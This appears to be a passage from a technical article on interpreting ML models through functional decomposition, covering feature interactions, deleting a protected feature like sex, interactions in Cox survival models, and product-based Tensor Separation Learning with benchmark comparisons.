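These results are compatible with a nearest-neighbor classifier full of interactions, because Ferrere and colleagues didn't test that kind of model and because variance gives small components much less weight than absolute values do. If a model has one main effect of typical size 1 and 100 uncorrelated interactions of typical size 0.01, the interactions make up half of the total absolute size but only about 1% of the variance.

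The measured amount of interaction also depends on the choice of decomposition. For the earlier product $x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.5, the generalized functional ANOVA assigns only 36% of the variance to the interaction. In the interventional decomposition, the main effects are constants, so the interaction accounts for all of the variance. A low-order summary can thus be accurate for most people in the data but give little information about how the model responds when one input changes. It can also be badly wrong for a few individuals, and Ferrere and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out higher-order effects.

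### Removing a protected feature

Interactions also matter when removing a feature from a trained model. Subtracting the Shapley value of payment history from the applicant's 50 points leaves 20, of which 10 still come from the interaction. Deleting every component that contains payment history leaves 10, the correct value for income alone.

Hiabu and colleagues used this method to remove sex from the two models described earlier. In the simulated salaries, deletion reduced the median gap between men and women from 29.79 to 10.57, while retraining without sex as a feature left the gap unchanged. On the Adult data, deletion had a much smaller advantage over retraining.

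The simulated salary equals weekly hours, plus 20 for men. If half of the people are men, averaging over sex gives everyone a salary of their weekly hours plus 10, so only the ten-hour difference in working time remains.

To call the result free of the direct effect of sex, we need a causal assumption. Sex may influence the other features and the outcome, but none of the other features may influence sex, and no hidden cause may affect both. If $U$ is the set of protected features and $V$ contains the rest, then

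$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_V = x_V)\bigr] = \int f(x)\,p_U(x_U)\,dx_U$$

The left side is the expected prediction if we set the other features by intervention. The right side is what remains after the deletion. Hiabu and colleagues think this structure may be realistic in many fairness problems, but they note that the true structure is generally unknown, including for the Adult data.

Deleting sex doesn't remove any effect it has through other features. If women work fewer paid hours because employers refuse to give them more, part of the remaining gap of 10.57 may be unfair too. The method also works only if the model learned the extra 20 units from sex. If working hours identified sex perfectly, the trees could learn the whole gap from hours, and then deleting sex would change nothing.

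### Survival models

Some interactions come from the scale of the prediction, and survival models are a clear example. These models predict how long it takes until an event such as death. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs among people who have not yet had it. In the Cox model, a standard choice since 1972, the hazard $h$ and the probability $S$ of surviving to time $t$ are

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_dx_d}, \qquad S(t \mid x) = \exp\Bigl(-\int_0^t h(u \mid x)\,du\Bigr)$$

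*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* proves that the hazard and the survival probability contain interactions even when the logarithm of the hazard is additive in the features. For example, suppose the hazard is 0.1 per year and each of two risk factors doubles it. The hazard is then 0.2 with either factor alone and 0.4 with both, so the discrete derivative of the hazard for the two factors is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1 per year.

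| Prediction | Neither factor | One factor | Both factors | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-hazard | −2.30 | −1.61 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Hazard | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Survival to 1 year | 90.5% | 81.9% | 67.0% | −6 points |
| Survival to 5 years | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% | 1 point |
| Survival to 10 years | 36.8% | 13.5% | 1.8% | 12 points |

The interaction in survival even changes sign over time, although the model combines the two factors in the same way throughout.

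The paper's decomposition, SurvFD, separates components that change over time from those that do not. This separation can be misleading even on the log-hazard scale. One simulated model contained the term $x_1x_3^2\log(t+1)$, with independent standard normal features. Averaging over $x_3$ leaves $x_1\log(t+1)$, so the first feature has a main effect that changes over time, even though the model's only term in $x_1$ alone did not. On the hazard and survival scales, time dependence can also spread to larger groups of features.

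A companion method, SurvSHAP-IQ, computes n-Shapley values at chosen times. In a boosted-tree model of survival with an eye cancer, a small tumor diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. The paper suggests that the model treats the two features as redundant. The negative interaction could also come from the survival scale, as in the table above. Survival can't exceed 100%, so two protective factors can have a negative interaction even if the log-hazard is additive. Applying the method to the log-hazard as well would help to distinguish between these explanations.

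The method also handles mixed inputs. In a breast-cancer model that combined tissue images with clinical data, it found that one patient's image patches interacted with each other, as did the clinical features, but it found no interactions between the two kinds.

A defender of additive decomposition can reply that the components still add up exactly at every time, and that these interactions are real. In the example, removing one risk factor raises one-year survival by about 15 points for someone with both factors and by about 9 points for someone with only one, which a doctor would want to know. A list of single-feature numbers fails on the survival scale, and the paper itself recommends second-order explanations. Anyone who mainly wants to know how the model combines its features can explain the log-hazard, though patients will find that harder to interpret. The theory covers only models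 in which the features multiply the hazard, and the experiments did not test interactions among more than two features.

### Products instead of sums

The Cox hazard is a product with one factor per feature, so we can describe it completely without listing any interactions. In *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, Liu and Hiabu (2026) build a more general model from such products. They also criticize describing models as sums, although Hiabu co-wrote the work on the interventional decomposition. They argue that main effects and interactions can cancel in a Shapley value, that partial dependence plots omit interactions, and that both methods can depend on the model's behavior where there are few data.

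Their model, Tensor Separation Learning, has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{R}\Bigl(\lambda_\ell^{+}\prod_{j=1}^{d} a_{\ell j}(x_j) - \lambda_\ell^{-}\prod_{j=1}^{d} b_{\ell j}(x_j)\Bigr)$$

where every factor $a_{\ell j}$ and $b_{\ell j}$ is positive. The algorithm fits one stage $\ell$ at a time to the errors left by the earlier stages. The lender who approves anyone with a high income or a flawless payment history needs only one stage, because

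$$x_1 \text{ OR } x_2 = 1 - (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2)$$

The model would use a tiny positive number in place of each zero factor.

If we average a product over all features but one, the remaining factor is only multiplied by a constant, which is not true of a sum. One partial dependence curve per feature is therefore enough to reconstruct each product, up to a constant factor.

To show that a sum can hide a feature's effect, Liu and Hiabu simulated the outcome $x_1^2x_2(1 + x_3)$ with independent features. Because $1 + x_3$ averages zero, the partial dependence plot for $x_1$ is flat, even though $x_1$ strongly affects the outcome. Their model's curves recovered the quadratic shape.

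The full additive decomposition doesn't miss this effect either. In their simulation, $x_1^2$ averages 1 and $x_2$ averages −1. With $a = x_1^2 - 1$, $b = x_2 + 1$ and $u = 1 + x_3$, which all average zero, the function is

$$x_1^2x_2(1 + x_3) = -u - au + bu + abu$$

The four components are the main effect of $x_3$, two pair components and a triple component. With the variances used in the simulation, the two components that contain $x_1$ account for exactly two thirds of the total variance. The example is therefore an objection to using partial dependence plots alone. It also shows that a product can be much shorter than a sum of components, since one product replaces all four.

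Liu and Hiabu also compared prediction errors on 27 data sets. Among the models they class as interpretable, theirs was best on 5, an older product model on 13 and the explainable boosting machine on 5. The table gives four of the results, and lower errors are better.

| Data set | Explainable boosting machine | Tensor Separation Learning, up to 10 stages | Deep boosted trees (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|
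| Social mobility | 20.21 | 9.48 | 17.65 |
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 624 | 369 |
| California house prices | 48,866 | 49,376 | 44,971 |
| Red wine quality | 0.599 | 0.644 | 0.559 |

These errors come from a single train-test split of each data set, so small differences may not be meaningful. On the auction data, the model limited to pairs had almost five times the error of the deep trees, which suggests that interactions among three or more features matter there. On the California data, its error was only about 9% higher than that of the deep trees.

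Liu and Hiabu note that the social mobility data are known to be additive on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of a positive product is a sum, so a GAM of the logarithm might do just as well, which makes the result weaker evidence against additive models. The same argument applies to the auction data only if a similar transformation exists, and in general none exists for a difference of two products.

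Products can also cancel each other. In the California model, the first stage has high factors for the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and for the latitude of the Bay Area. Multiplying them also gives high prices to places in the inland desert that have both a high longitude factor and a high latitude factor. The second stage subtracts the excess, so someone who looked only at the first stage would overestimate the model's desert prices.

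The factors are also not unique. If the data contain only young people with short payment histories and old people with long ones, doubling the age factor for the young and halving the history factor for short histories leaves every prediction in the data unchanged. Separate training runs can therefore produce different curves for equally good models, which Liu and Hiabu call the main limitation of their approach. Additive models have a similar ambiguity during training, but once a model is trained, choosing a value function determines exactly one set of components. These components can also be computed for existing models, whereas Tensor Separation Learning requires training a new one.
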